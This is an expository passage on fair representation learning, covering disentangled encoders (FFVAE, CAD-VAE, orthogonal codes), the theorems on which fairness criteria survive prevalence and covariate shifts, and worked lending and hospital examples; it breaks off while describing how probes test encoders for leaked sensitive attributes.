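Independent coordinates may still correspond poorly to the factors a person would name. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no method can rule out this mismatch from unlabelled records alone without further assumptions. The theorem applies to any z with at least two coordinates and a density that factorises, p(z) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_d). For any such z, infinitely many one-to-one functions f give f(z) the same distribution as z, even though every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z.

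A rotation shows why. Suppose two independent standard normal factors generate the records: s, which is sensitive, and t, which is not. Turning the axes by 45° gives

u = (s + t)/√2 and v = (s − t)/√2

The rotated variables u and v are also independent standard normals, so this code, like the original, has zero total correlation. A decoder that receives u and v can undo the rotation and generate exactly the same records, so both codes fit the data equally well. But if the encoder finds u and v, and the owner drops u to protect s, a vendor can still use v to guess correctly 75% of the time whether s is above or below average.

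For distributions that are not normal, the proof converts each coordinate to a normal distribution, rotates the coordinates, and converts them back. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) stress in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the result holds even with unlimited data.

The theorem concerns arbitrary data, so it does not rule out disentanglement in practice. Real data have structure, and an encoder's design may favour s and t over u and v. Such built-in preferences are called inductive biases, and Locatello and colleagues want researchers to state which ones they rely on. One reason to pursue disentanglement is that *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* (2019) reports that representations with higher disentanglement scores tended to give fairer predictions.

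Claims that an encoder needs no labels deserve a close look. *FairDRL-ST* (Zhao, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder for forecasting urban transport demand that separates out sensitive information without group labels. Yet its system diagram includes a discriminator that compares the true sensitive attribute with a generated one, so training does seem to use information about the attribute.

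### A coordinate for each sensitive attribute

The Flexibly Fair VAE (FFVAE), which Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, uses labels to fix where each sensitive attribute goes. It divides the code into a sensitive block b, with one coordinate b_j for each sensitive attribute a_j, and a block z for everything else. Training maximises

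E[log p(x | z, b)] + α·E[log p(a | b)] − γ·KL( q(z, b) ‖ q(z) × q(b₁) × q(b₂) × … ) − KL( q(z, b | x) ‖ p(z, b) )

- The reconstruction term rewards the decoder for rebuilding the record from both blocks.
- The predictiveness term, weighted by α, rewards each b_j for predicting its own attribute. The predicted probability that a_j = 1 is 1/(1 + exp(−b_j)), so this term needs no extra network.
- The disentanglement term, weighted by γ, is a total correlation. It pushes each b_j towards independence from z and from the other sensitive coordinates. The coordinates within z may depend on one another, because the owner never needs to separate them.
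- The last term keeps the codes close to the prior, as in any VAE.

In FFVAE, α sets how strongly training pushes the code to reveal the sensitive attribute, whereas in LAFTR it weights the task loss. FFVAE has no task loss, so the data's owner can train it before knowing what the data will be used for.

The adversary in FFVAE is the discriminator that estimates the total correlation. It receives real codes and shuffled ones, which combine z from one record, b₁ from a second and b₂ from a third. Creager and colleagues found that the discriminator did not scale to photographs of faces, so for those they used a direct but biased estimate of the total correlation instead.

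### One applicant with two sensitive attributes

For example, a lender might train FFVAE with two sensitive attributes, sex (a₁ = 1 for women) and age band (a₂ = 1 for people over 50). One applicant is a 58-year-old woman. The encoder receives her income, occupation and other details, but not her sex or age, and outputs z = (0.3, −1.1, 0.7) and b = (2.2, 1.4).

The value b₁ = 2.2 corresponds to a 90% probability that she is a woman, and b₂ = 1.4 to an 80% probability that she is over 50. In training, her contribution to the predictiveness term is α × (ln 0.9 + ln 0.8), or −0.33α. It would approach zero as both probabilities approached 100%. Calculating this contribution requires her true sex and age band, but using the finished encoder does not, which is useful where the law restricts collecting them.

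The lender can then release different versions of her code:

| To protect | Release | Her code |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | z and b₂ | (0.3, −1.1, 0.7, 1.4) |
| Age band | z and b₁ | (0.3, −1.1, 0.7, 2.2) |
| Sex, age band and their combinations | z | (0.3, −1.1, 0.7) |

To keep every code the same length, the lender can replace a coordinate with random noise instead of dropping it. An adversarial encoder built for one fixed choice of attributes would need separate training for each row of the table, so three attributes would require seven encoders and ten would require 1,023. However, the lender must remove or replace the sensitive coordinates before releasing the codes, because the full code directly reveals each person's probable sex and age band.

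Protecting combinations of attributes requires all the blocks to be jointly independent. Suppose the four combinations of sex and age band are equally common, and a coordinate of z is high for younger women and older men and low for older women and younger men. Neither sex nor age band can be predicted from this coordinate alone, but a vendor that refused everyone with a low value would refuse every older woman. A penalty that checked z against b₁ and b₂ separately would miss this. Total correlation detects it because it measures dependence among all the blocks at once.

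### What labels repair

Labels for the sensitive attribute remove the part of the theorem's ambiguity that matters for fairness. Rotating b₁ into z would make b₁ a worse predictor of sex, so the predictiveness term penalizes it. The coordinates of z can still rotate among themselves, but this is harmless if the owner always releases z as a whole. Labels can't help with attributes that nobody recorded. If the lender has no data on religion, for example, information about it can stay anywhere in the code.

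Making the rest of the code independent of b_j protects a_j only if b_j captures the attribute completely. Suppose b and z are independent standard normals, and a person belongs to group 1 whenever 0.9b + 0.44z is positive. Then b predicts the group correctly 86% of the time. The disentanglement term is satisfied perfectly, but after the owner drops b, a vendor can still use z to predict the group correctly 64% of the time. Creager and colleagues therefore check both how well b_j predicts a_j and how well the rest of the code predicts it.

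The total correlation penalty applies to sampled codes, but an owner may prefer to release the means μ, which do not vary between draws. In Locatello and colleagues' experiments, stronger penalties generally reduced the total correlation of the samples but increased that of the means. With FFVAE, classifiers trained on the means were more accurate than those trained on samples, but had much larger demographic parity gaps.

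### Codes with perpendicular means

Sarhan, Navab and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness by Learning Orthogonal Disentangled Representations*, use two blocks, a target code z_T for the label Y and a residual code z_S for the sensitive attribute. The idea is that sensitive information is less likely to leak into z_T if it has somewhere else to go. Their method minimises

L_T + L_S + λ_E·L_E + λ_OD·L_OD

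L_T is the loss from predicting Y from z_T, and L_S is the loss from predicting A from z_S. L_OD contains a KL term for each code, with priors whose means are perpendicular vectors. In two dimensions, the means are (1, 0) for z_T and (0, 1) for z_S. L_E applies the classifier for A to z_T and measures how far its output is from an even split between the groups.

Two codes can have perpendicular means and still be dependent. If w is a random number with mean zero, the codes z_T = (1 + w, 0) and z_S = (0, 1 + w) have perpendicular means, yet each determines the other exactly. After testing their objective with parts removed, Sarhan and colleagues also concluded that orthogonality needs to be combined with the entropy term L_E.

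The entropy term reintroduces an adversary, since it trains the encoder to keep a classifier from predicting A from z_T. This adversary is weak because the published objective trains the classifier to predict A from z_S and also adjusts its weights to reduce L_E, so nothing trains it to find A in z_T. The entropy term also pushes the classifier's predicted probabilities toward an even split, which is the wrong target when groups differ in size. The Adult census data are two-thirds men, so a calibrated classifier that learned nothing from z_T would give everyone a 67% probability of being a man.

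Unlike FFVAE, this method needs a target label during training. Sarhan and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest adding a reconstruction task to avoid it.

### Why correlated factors cannot have independent codes

FFVAE and the method of Sarhan and colleagues both aim for independent blocks, but the factors behind real records are usually correlated. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) proved that independent blocks cannot completely represent two correlated factors, even if every training record has every label. If one block determined the first factor and another determined the second, the blocks would be dependent because the factors are.

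Take an applicant's age A and length of credit history T, both normally distributed and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.8. If b = A, a natural code for T that is independent of b is

z = T − 0.8A

which measures credit history relative to what is usual at that age. This z accounts for only 36% of the variance in credit history, so a vendor who needs T has lost most of it.

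Suppose the lender expands into a region where age and credit history are uncorrelated, perhaps because many older residents immigrated recently. The encoder still calculates T − 0.8A, which now has a correlation of −0.62 with age. Even after the owner drops b, a vendor can use z to guess whether someone is older than average and be right 71% of the time, compared with 50% in the training population. Raw credit history would reveal nothing about age in the new region. The encoder adds this information by correcting for a correlation that doesn't exist there. Similarly, the adversarially trained score in Zhang and colleagues' example favoured one group once the difference between the groups shrank.

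The VAE prior also makes it harder to separate correlated factors, because it treats the coordinates as independent. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, use the example of foot length and height. If a model gave each its own independent coordinate, it would generate tall people with small feet as often as tall people with large feet. A model with one coordinate for overall size and another for the remaining difference can fit the data better. They proved that if the factors are correlated and the prior has independent coordinates, a model can match the distribution of the data only by mixing the factors. FFVAE's predictiveness term works against this mixing, so the result depends on the balance between that term and the rest of the objective.

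Träuble and colleagues consider two remedies. One uses a few labels to correct the code after training, and the other trains on pairs of observations that differ in only some factors. Successive video frames of a robot arm provide such pairs. Pairs may be impossible to obtain for people, because nobody can record the same person with a different race.

### Independence among people with the same label

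Funke and colleagues propose a weaker condition, conditional independence. With a block z_Y for the label and a block z_A for the sensitive attribute, it requires

I(z_Y; z_A | Y) = 0 and I(z_Y; z_A | A) = 0

The blocks z_A and z_Y must be independent of each other among people with the same label Y, and also among people in the same group A. z_Y can then contain only the information about A that can be inferred from Y. If z_A determines A, the first condition implies that z_Y is independent of A given Y (class-conditional invariance), so predictions made from z_Y alone satisfy equalized odds.

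The table compares the conditions in a case with an exact solution. Two normally distributed attributes have a correlation of 0.8 in training and 0 afterwards, and the model estimates each attribute from noisy measurements of both. The table gives the share of the attributes' variance that the estimates explain.

| Training objective | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 91.9% | 87.6% |
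| Accuracy with independent blocks | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy with conditionally independent blocks | 90.9% | 90.9% |

The accuracy-only model estimates the first attribute as 0.81 times its own measurement plus 0.14 times the other attribute's measurement. Using the second measurement helps offset noise while the attributes are correlated, but makes the estimate worse once they are not. Forcing the blocks to be independent changes the second weight to −0.46, which is worse in both populations. Requiring conditional independence instead sets it to zero. Accuracy is then one percentage point lower in training but does not drop after the shift.

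For larger problems, Funke and colleagues again use a discriminator, but shuffle blocks only among records that share an attribute's value. This works for categories such as sex, though not for continuous attributes such as exact age. They also avoid VAEs in their experiments, because the VAE objective pushes all coordinates towards unconditional independence.

### A block for what the label and the attribute share

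Another way to handle correlation between the label and the sensitive attribute is to give the information they share its own block. *README* (2020) had already added a third code to the target and protected ones, with a total correlation penalty to separate the three. *CAD-VAE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses four blocks: z_Y for the label, z_S for the sensitive attribute, z_R for what the two share, and z_X for everything else. One classifier predicts the label from z_Y and z_R, and another predicts the sensitive attribute from z_S and z_R.

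This arrangement avoids the conflict that Funke and colleagues identified, because Y and A can be correlated through z_R while all the blocks remain independent. In the credit example, suppose that

A = √0.8·r + √0.2·e₁ and T = √0.8·r + √0.2·e₂

where r, e₁ and e₂ are independent standard normals. Age and credit history then have a correlation of 0.8, although the three components are independent. The owner still has to decide what to do with the shared component r. Releasing only e₂ reveals nothing about age but keeps just 20% of the variance in credit history. Releasing r as well preserves credit history completely, but also reveals 80% of the variance in age. In Ma and colleagues' face images, where the label is smiling and the sensitive attribute is gender, z_R captures features such as make-up and moustaches, so a vendor who receives it can still learn a good deal about gender.

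CAD-VAE minimises

L_VAE + L_y + L_s + λ_CMI·L_CMI + L_TC + λ_LRI·L_LRI

L_VAE is the VAE objective with its sign reversed, L_y and L_s are the losses of the two classifiers, and L_TC is the total correlation among z_Y, z_S and z_R. L_LRI encourages z_R to hold the shared information without capturing everything about Y and A. L_CMI, the conditional mutual information term, is meant to make the predicted label carry no information about the predicted attribute once z_R is known.

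An adversarial discriminator estimates the total correlation, as in FactorVAE. For L_CMI, Ma and colleagues train two "opponent" classifiers, one to predict A from z_Y and the other to predict Y from z_S, while the encoder learns to make their outputs as uncertain as possible.

The opponents do not receive z_R, however, so the loss that the encoder minimises no longer conditions on it. Ma and colleagues justify this by showing that the simpler quantity is a lower bound on the one they want to reduce. Lowering a lower bound may not lower the quantity above it, a problem that Funke and colleagues point out in other methods that minimise mutual information. Suppose z_Y and z_R are separate fair coin tosses, and a person belongs to group 1 whenever the two results differ. An opponent that receives only z_Y can do no better than chance at guessing the group, so the loss indicates complete success.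 But a vendor who receives both z_Y and z_R, which CAD-VAE's own classifier uses to predict the label, can identify everyone's group without error.

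## What can be proved about fairness before and after a shift

Adversarial and disentangled encoders are trained for either marginal or class-conditional invariance. Short proofs show what each condition guarantees for every model that later uses the representation Z, and under which shifts that guarantee still holds. All of the proofs assume that the encoder stays fixed while the population changes.

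### From invariance to a fairness criterion

Suppose a vendor approves everyone whose representation Z falls in some set S. The approval rate in group a is P(Z ∈ S | A = a). Under marginal invariance, Z has the same distribution in every group, so the approval rate is the same in every group for any S. The decisions therefore satisfy demographic parity.

Class-conditional invariance works the same way within each label. For each y, P(Z ∈ S | Y = y, A = a) is the same in every group. This probability is the true positive rate when y = 1 and the false positive rate when y = 0, so the decisions satisfy equalized odds. As Parikh and colleagues note, both proofs require that the vendor's model and cut-off do not use A. A vendor who learns A from another source and sets a different cut-off for each group can break either criterion.

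Real encoders hide A imperfectly, and Madras and colleagues showed that for such encoders the best adversary's score limits the parity gap of any classifier on Z. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017) had already proved an equivalent bound in *Provably Fair Representations* and identified the best adversary. This adversary guesses "group 1" whenever P(A = 1 | Z) is at least P(A = 1), so if group 1 makes up 5% of the population, it guesses "group 1" for anyone whose probability of belonging to that group, given Z, is at least 5%.

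Two groups with a small parity gap can still have a large ratio between their selection rates. The 80 percent rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses this ratio. Suppose one value of Z occurs in 1% of group 1 and 0.1% of group 0. An employer that interviews only people with that value creates a parity gap of 0.9 percentage points but selects group 1 at ten times the rate of group 0. McNamara and colleagues prove that limiting this ratio requires limiting how strongly any single value of Z can indicate one group, which is stricter than requiring a low average score for the adversary.

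### The errors that demographic parity forces

Let π_a be the prevalence in group a, P(Y = 1 | A = a), and let e_a be the share of the group for whom the model's decision is wrong. If a model approves 44% of a group in which only 20% have a positive label, at least 24% of its decisions in that group are wrong. In general,

e_a ≥ |P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − π_a|

Under demographic parity both groups have the same approval rate r, so

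e₀ + e₁ ≥ |r − π₀| + |r − π₁| ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

The last step follows from the triangle inequality, because the distances from π₀ to r and from r to π₁ add up to at least the distance from π₀ to π₁. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved this bound for every encoder and classifier in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, and Parikh and colleagues also credit it to a 2019 paper by McNamara and colleagues. So at least one group's error rate must be at least half the difference in prevalence. In the lending example, where 80% of group 0 and 50% of group 1 would repay, the two error rates add up to at least 30 percentage points under demographic parity, so at least one group's error rate is 15% or more. If the approval rates may differ by up to Δ, the same steps lower the minimum sum to |π₀ − π₁| − Δ.

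The bound cannot be tightened in general, because some cases meet it exactly. In Zhao and Gordon's example, the label coincides with group membership, so the prevalences are 0 and 1. Approving everyone satisfies demographic parity, but it is always right for one group and always wrong for the other, so the two error rates add up to 1, which is also the difference between the prevalences.

The overall error rate can hide this loss of accuracy because it weights each group by its size, while the bound weights both groups equally. In the Adult census data, 31% of men and 11% of women are high earners, and two-thirds of the people are men. Suppose a model correctly identifies every high earner but also wrongly labels another 20% of women as high earners. It would satisfy demographic parity, since it labels 31% of each group as high earners. Its overall error rate would be below 7%, but all the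 errors would be on women.

Whether these errors are harmful depends on the labels. McNamara and colleagues note that when past decisions were biased, a fairness measure that does not depend on them may be more suitable. If an employer's records understate how many women were qualified, some predictions counted as errors are actually correct. The bound is more troubling when the labels are reliable, as with a confirmed disease. Zhao and colleagues give it as a reason to consider equal error rates instead, a criterion that a perfect predictor always meets. Zhao and Gordon also prove that if the best rule for predicting Y is nearly the same in both groups, fair representations help make the groups' error rates more similar.

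### Criteria that cannot hold together

The approval rate in each group combines its true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR):

r_a = π_a · TPR_a + (1 − π_a) · FPR_a

If equalized odds holds, both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, and subtracting one approval rate from the other leaves

r₀ − r₁ = (π₀ − π₁)(TPR − FPR)

When prevalences differ, the right-hand side is zero only if TPR equals FPR, meaning the model approves people with positive and negative labels equally often. A model that tells them apart can therefore satisfy demographic parity or equalized odds, but not both. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) extends the argument from single decisions to scores and features. If Z satisfies both kinds of invariance and the prevalences differ, Z has the same distribution for positive and negative labels, so it contains no information about Y.

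When two groups have different prevalences, π₀ and π₁, calibration conflicts with both kinds of invariance. A calibrated score's average in each group equals that group's prevalence. Marginal invariance would make the two averages equal, so a calibrated score cannot satisfy it. Under class-conditional invariance, the score averages m₁ among people with Y = 1 and m₀ among people with Y = 0, in both groups. The groups' overall averages then differ by (π₀ − π₁)(m₁ − m₀), and calibration requires this difference to equal π₀ − π₁. So m₁ − m₀ must be 1, which happens only if the score is 1 for every positive case and 0 for every negative one.

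| If prevalences differ | Marginal invariance | Class-conditional invariance |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Guaranteed | Only if TPR = FPR |
| Equalized odds | Only if TPR = FPR | Guaranteed |
| Calibration by group | Impossible | Only for a perfect score |

Class-conditional invariance allows a perfect predictor, so the error bound does not apply, but the constraint can still remove useful information. Parikh and colleagues consider a disease that tends to be more severe in one group than in the other. To give sick patients the same distribution of Z in both groups, the encoder has to assign the same value of Z to patients from different groups whose severity differs. A doctor can then no longer infer the same severity from the same value of Z in both groups.

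A regulator cannot avoid these conflicts by testing a list of narrower criteria. Smola and Smola prove that if the groups' data differ at all, satisfying any finite list of comparisons between group averages leaves another comparison on which the groups differ. Only full invariance removes all such differences, and it has the drawbacks described above. Partial invariance keeps some predictive signal, but Smola and Smola also show that keeping the same amount of signal requires giving up more fairness as the prevalences differ more.

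### What a prevalence shift preserves

The distribution of Z among people with a given label and group depends only on the encoder and on P(X | Y, A). A prevalence shift changes neither, so

Q(Z | Y, A) = P(Z | Y, A)

Parikh and colleagues prove that class-conditional invariance survives the shift: if the distributions of Z within each class matched across groups before the shift, they still match afterwards. This guarantee applies to the representation, so it still holds if a vendor trains a new classifier on Z after the shift.

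Marginal invariance has no such protection. The overall distribution of Z in a group is a mixture:

Q(Z | A = a) = π′_a · P(Z | Y = 1, A = a) + (1 − π′_a) · P(Z | Y = 0, A = a)

where π′_a is the new prevalence. In training, the encoder made these mixtures equal at the old prevalences. If those prevalences differed and Z is useful for predicting Y, the parts of the mixtures must differ between groups to compensate. New prevalences change the weights on the parts, and the mixtures generally stop matching.

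Asiaee and Aryan prove the corresponding result for any fixed model. Under prevalence shift, each group keeps its true and false positive rates, so the equalized odds gap does not change. A model trained the ordinary way therefore keeps its gap as reliably as one built on a fair encoder. Exact class-conditional invariance has the advantage that the gap starts at zero for every classifier on Z.

### A one-bit example

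Suppose an encoder reduces each patient's record to one bit, and a hospital flags every patient with Z = 1 for a follow-up test. In the training population, 40% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 have the disease. Consider two encoders that both give Z = 1 to 80% of the sick patients in each group:

- The marginal encoder also gives Z = 1 to 20% of healthy patients in group 0 and 35% in group 1.
- The conditional encoder gives Z = 1 to 20% of healthy patients in both groups.

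With the marginal encoder, the hospital flags

group 0: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.44

group 1: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.44

Z has the same distribution in both groups, so no adversary can predict the group from Z better than chance. The encoder makes the distributions match by adding false alarms in group 1, where 32% of decisions are wrong, compared with 20% in group 0. With the conditional encoder, 20% of decisions are wrong in each group.

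Suppose the prevalence in group 1 rises to 40%, while sick patients and healthy patients each look the same as before. With the marginal encoder, the hospital now flags 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.53 of group 1, which opens a gap of 9 percentage points between the groups. If the groups are equally large, an adversary can now guess a patient's group correctly 54.5% of the time.

| Encoder and population | Flagged, group 0 | Flagged, group 1 | Parity gap | Odds gap |
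|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, training | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Marginal, after the rise | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Conditional, training | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Conditional, after the rise | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |

The odds gap in the table is the sum of the differences in true and false positive rates, and the shift doesn't change it for either encoder. The conditional encoder's parity gap is always 0.6 times the difference in prevalence. It fell to zero only because the shift happened to make the two prevalences equal. If the prevalence in group 1 had risen to 60%, the gap would again have been 12 points, with group 1 flagged more often.

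Predictive parity also changes with the shift. With the conditional encoder, 73% of flagged patients in group 0 have the disease. In group 1, the share is 50% before the rise in prevalence and 73% after it. Asiaee and Aryan show that this share changes nonlinearly with prevalence, whereas the flagging rate changes linearly.

### When demographic parity can survive

The slope of that straight line is TPR_a − FPR_a. A model that separates sick from healthy patients well has a steep slope, and its flagging rate responds strongly to prevalence. If demographic parity holds before a shift, it holds afterwards only if

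(π′₀ − π₀)(TPR₀ − FPR₀) = (π′₁ − π₁)(TPR₁ − FPR₁)

For the marginal encoder, the slopes are 0.60 in group 0 and 0.45 in group 1. Parity would hold if prevalence rose by 3 points in group 0 and 4 points in group 1, but such a match would be a coincidence. A rise of 10 points in both groups would create a gap of 1.5 points.

Parity can fail even when prevalence changes by the same factor in every group, contrary to another remark by Asiaee and Aryan. Their own formula implies that if both prevalences rise by half, to 60% and 30%, the marginal encoder leads the hospital to flag 56% of group 0 and 48.5% of group 1.

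An owner who knows each group's true and false positive rates can use the formula to forecast the parity gap in a new population from the new prevalences alone, without waiting for individual labels.

Asiaee and Aryan tested the theory on artificial data, where a classifier's odds gap stayed near 3 points however much they changed the prevalences, while its parity gap ranged from almost zero to over 20 points. On the Adult data, they resampled men and women to create new prevalences. An unadjusted classifier had a parity gap of 14.9 points when the prevalences were 20% and 25%, and 21.6 points when they were 8% and 45%. Both experiments hold P(X | Y, A) fixed by construction, so they confirm the algebra but cannot show how often real shifts take this form.

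### When the features change too

Suppose the hospital that serves most of group 1 buys a new scanner, and the encoder now gives Z = 1 to only 60% of that group's sick patients. P(X | Y = 1, A = 1) has changed, so the proof no longer applies. The conditional encoder's true positive rates are now 80% for group 0 and 60% for group 1, so class-conditional invariance fails and the odds gap rises from 0 to 20 points. With a prevalence of 40% in both groups, the hospital flags 44% of group 0 and 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 36% of group 1, so demographic parity also fails.

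The same failure can occur without new equipment. Suppose the encoder gives Z = 1 to 90% of severe cases and 50% of mild ones. If a quarter of the sick patients in group 1 have mild disease, the true positive rate is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 80%. If the disease then spreads mainly in its mild form, until three-quarters of cases are mild, the rate falls to 60%. Someone who records only "sick" or "healthy" would see a rise in prevalence but not the change in severity among sick patients.

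Revised diagnostic criteria, one of Parikh and colleagues' examples of prevalence shift, often add cases that doctors previously missed or excluded. If those cases look different from the ones diagnosed earlier, P(X | Y, A) changes along with the prevalence, and the assumption fails.

### Changing only the group mix

If the groups' shares of the population change but P(X, Y | A) does not, a fixed encoder and classifier give the same rates within each group. The parity gap and the odds gap are differences between these rates, so neither gap changes. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab et al., 2022) proves this for a broad class of measures that compare outcomes between groups.

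What does move is the overall approval rate. Let s be group 1's share of the population. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, write the overall rate as

r₀ + s(r₁ − r₀)

In the lending example, the lender approves 80% of group 0 and 60% of group 1. The overall approval rate is 70% when the groups are equally large and 78% when group 1 is a tenth of the applicants, but the gap between the groups is 20 points in both cases. As s goes from 0 to 1, the overall rate changes by exactly the parity gap. Taturyan and colleagues use this to define demographic parity as an approval rate that stays constant when the group mix changes.

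Overall accuracy can also change. Before any shift, the marginal encoder in the hospital example has an error rate of 20% in group 0 and 32% in group 1. Its overall error rate is 26% if the groups are equal in size and 31% if group 1 makes up nine-tenths of the patients.

The result depends on how the owner defines the groups. If women of all ages form one group and its members become older on average, P(X, Y | A) changes for that group, and both gaps can change. The result also applies only to a fixed encoder. Training a new one on the new mix of groups would change each group's weight in the loss, and possibly the gaps.

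### Every useful classifier is unfair somewhere

No useful representation can guarantee fairness if the shift is unrestricted. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) give a short proof of this for demographic parity in *Impossibility results for fair representations*.

1. Take any classifier that approves some possible records and refuses others, and any division of the records into two non-empty groups.
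2. If the classifier gives both answers within group 0, choose any record from group 1, then choose a record from group 0 that gets the opposite answer.
3. If it gives every record in group 0 the same answer, some record in group 1 must get the opposite one, because the classifier is not constant. Choose that record and any record from group 0.
4. Consider a population in which half the people have the record chosen from group 0 and half have the record chosen from group 1. The classifier approves everyone in one group and no one in the other, so the parity gap is 100 points.

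Any representation that takes more than one value allows a non-constant classifier, so it cannot guarantee demographic parity on every population. In the hospital example, the proof's counterexample is a population where every patient in group 0 has Z = 1 and every patient in group 1 has Z = 0.

The proof shows that such a population is possible, not that it is likely. Under prevalence shift alone, the conditional encoder's gap could be at most 60 points, and it would reach that only if everyone in one group were sick and everyone in the other healthy.

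Lechner and colleagues prove a similar result for equalized odds when a fixed rule determines each record's true label. If a classifier approves some records and refuses others, and is neither identical to this rule nor its exact opposite, then some records share a true label but receive different decisions. If one group contains a correctly classified record with that label and the other contains a misclassified one, then in a population of just those two records, one group is always classified correctly and the other always wrongly. The argument changes how common each record is but not its true label, so equalized odds, which is safe under prevalence shift, can fail completely under covariate shift. In one remaining case, a group has no members with the relevant label, and the proof relies on a convention that sets that group's undefined error rate to zero.

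#### Two tasks on one population

Another theorem, by Lechner and colleagues, concerns transfer tasks and applies even without a shift. Suppose a hospital wants to use one representation, Z, to predict both readmission and long stays. It wants Z to allow perfect predictions of both, and every classifier on Z to satisfy equalized odds for both. This is possible only if the two groups have the same prevalence of readmission and the same prevalence of long stays.

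This is because a perfect predictor of long stays is itself a classifier on Z, so it must satisfy equalized odds when readmission is the label. The share of readmitted patients who have long stays must therefore be the same in both groups, and so must the share among patients who are not readmitted. Swapping the two tasks shows that the readmission rates among long stays and among short stays must also match across groups. Together these rates determine how common each of the four combinations of readmission and length of stay is, so each combination must be equally common in both groups.

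The theorem as stated omits one exception. If the second task is the exact opposite of the first, such as predicting who will not be readmitted instead of who will, a single bit predicts both labels perfectly and satisfies equalized odds at any prevalence. If the tasks differ in any other way, an encoder designed for equalized odds on one label cannot guarantee it for the other without losing some accuracy.

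#### The bank branch

Lechner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bank whose training set has 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, while a local branch receives 80 applications from the first group and 37 from the second. They argue that fairness at the branch depends on the ratio of 80 to 37, which the designer of the representation cannot know in advance.

Changing this ratio does not by itself change the gap they define, which compares each group's approval rate. If the bank approves half of each group, it remains fair by their definition whether the ratio is 1 to 2 or 80 to 37. The branch becomes a problem if its applicants differ from the training set in other ways, for instance if one group's applicants have lower incomes there. Their example of two job openings that attract different pools of applicants fits the theorem better.

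Small samples can also produce a gap by chance. If a model approves 44% of each group in the long run, the difference in approval rates between 80 applicants from one group and 37 from the other has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. A branch could therefore record a large gap in one month without any shift in its population.

Lechner and colleagues also explain why their results seem to contradict the many papers that report fair representations. In most of those papers, the designer has access to the distribution on which fairness is later measured.

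### Limits on unfairness when the shift is bounded

Chen and colleagues ask how unfair a model can become if the new population differs from the old one by no more than a known amount. For each record x in group a, define a weight

ω_a(x) = Q(x | A = a) / P(x | A = a)

A weight of 2 means that the record is twice as common in the group as before. The weights average 1 over the training population, and their variance measures how far the group has shifted. If β_a is the training approval rate in group a, then

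parity gap after ≤ parity gap before + Σ over a of √( β_a(1 − β_a) · Var(ω_a) )

The new approval rate in each group is the average of ω_a times the decision, so the change in the rate is the covariance between the weights and the decision. A covariance can be no larger than the product of the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a yes-or-no decision is at most √(β_a(1 − β_a)). Adding the largest possible change in each group proves the limit.

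Chen and colleagues present the formula for covariate shift, but demographic parity does not depend on the labels, and the proof never uses them. The limit therefore holds for any shift in the inputs, provided that every record in the new population could also have occurred in training. Images from a new scanner may not meet this condition, in which case the weights are not finite.

Suppose a model approves 44% of each group and the weights have a standard deviation of 0.2 in both. The gap between the groups' approval rates can then grow by at most 20 percentage points. An approval rate β can change most when it is near one half, because β(1 − β) is largest there.

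This limit exactly equals the gap in Lechner and colleagues' worst case. Keeping only the approved records in group 0 and only the refused records in group 1 produces a population in which the model approves everyone in group 0 and no one in group 1. The variances of the weights are then 1.27 and 0.79, and the formula gives 0.56 + 0.44 = 1, a gap of 100 points. The impossibility theorem is compatible with the bound because total unfairness requires a very large shift. An owner who can rule out large shifts can therefore rule out the worst outcomes.

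Knowing the type of shift gives a tighter limit. If P(X | Y, A) is fixed and the prevalence in group a changes by at most B_a, Chen and colleagues show that for two groups

parity gap after ≤ parity gap before + Σ over a of B_a · |TPR_a − FPR_a|

For the marginal encoder in the hospital example, the prevalence in group 1 rose by 20 points and the slope was 0.45. The limit is therefore 0.2 × 0.45 = 9 points, which equals the gap that appeared. If the inputs revealed exactly who was sick, the formula with weights would allow a gap of up to 25 points for the same shift. For the conditional encoder, the prevalence formula gives a limit of 12 + 12 = 24 points, but the gap fell to zero. The formula does not account for whether the groups' approval rates move together or apart, so it is most accurate when they move apart.

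Chen and colleagues conclude that accuracy and transferable fairness conflict, since a model with a larger gap between its true positive rate and false positive rate is more sensitive to a change in prevalence. This conflict applies only to demographic parity. A change in prevalence does not affect equalized odds at any level of accuracy.

The formulas were compared with real shifts in 1.6 million American census records from 2014 to 2018. The models were linear classifiers with a separate cut-off for each sex, not fair encoders, and they predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Between 2014 and 2018, the labels shifted more than the inputs did, and the prevalence formula overestimated the change in the parity gap but gave the right order of magnitude. Between states, the inputs shifted more, and the formula with weights was useful only for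 some cut-offs.

The census data satisfied each formula's assumptions only approximately. A move to another hospital or region may change prevalences and inputs at the same time. Chen and colleagues warn that, in such cases, their limits for covariate shift and prevalence shift can be combined only if the distribution after the first change and before the second is known.

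## Tests of whether the sensitive attribute can still be recovered

The proofs assume an invariance that real encoders may not achieve, even approximately. Researchers use probes to measure how much information about the sensitive attribute A remains in a trained encoder's output.

### The probing procedure

A careful test has three steps:

1. Freeze the encoder and use it to encode people whose records played no part in its training.
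2. Train several kinds of probe on some of these representations, such as a logistic regression, an ensemble of decision trees and a neural network.
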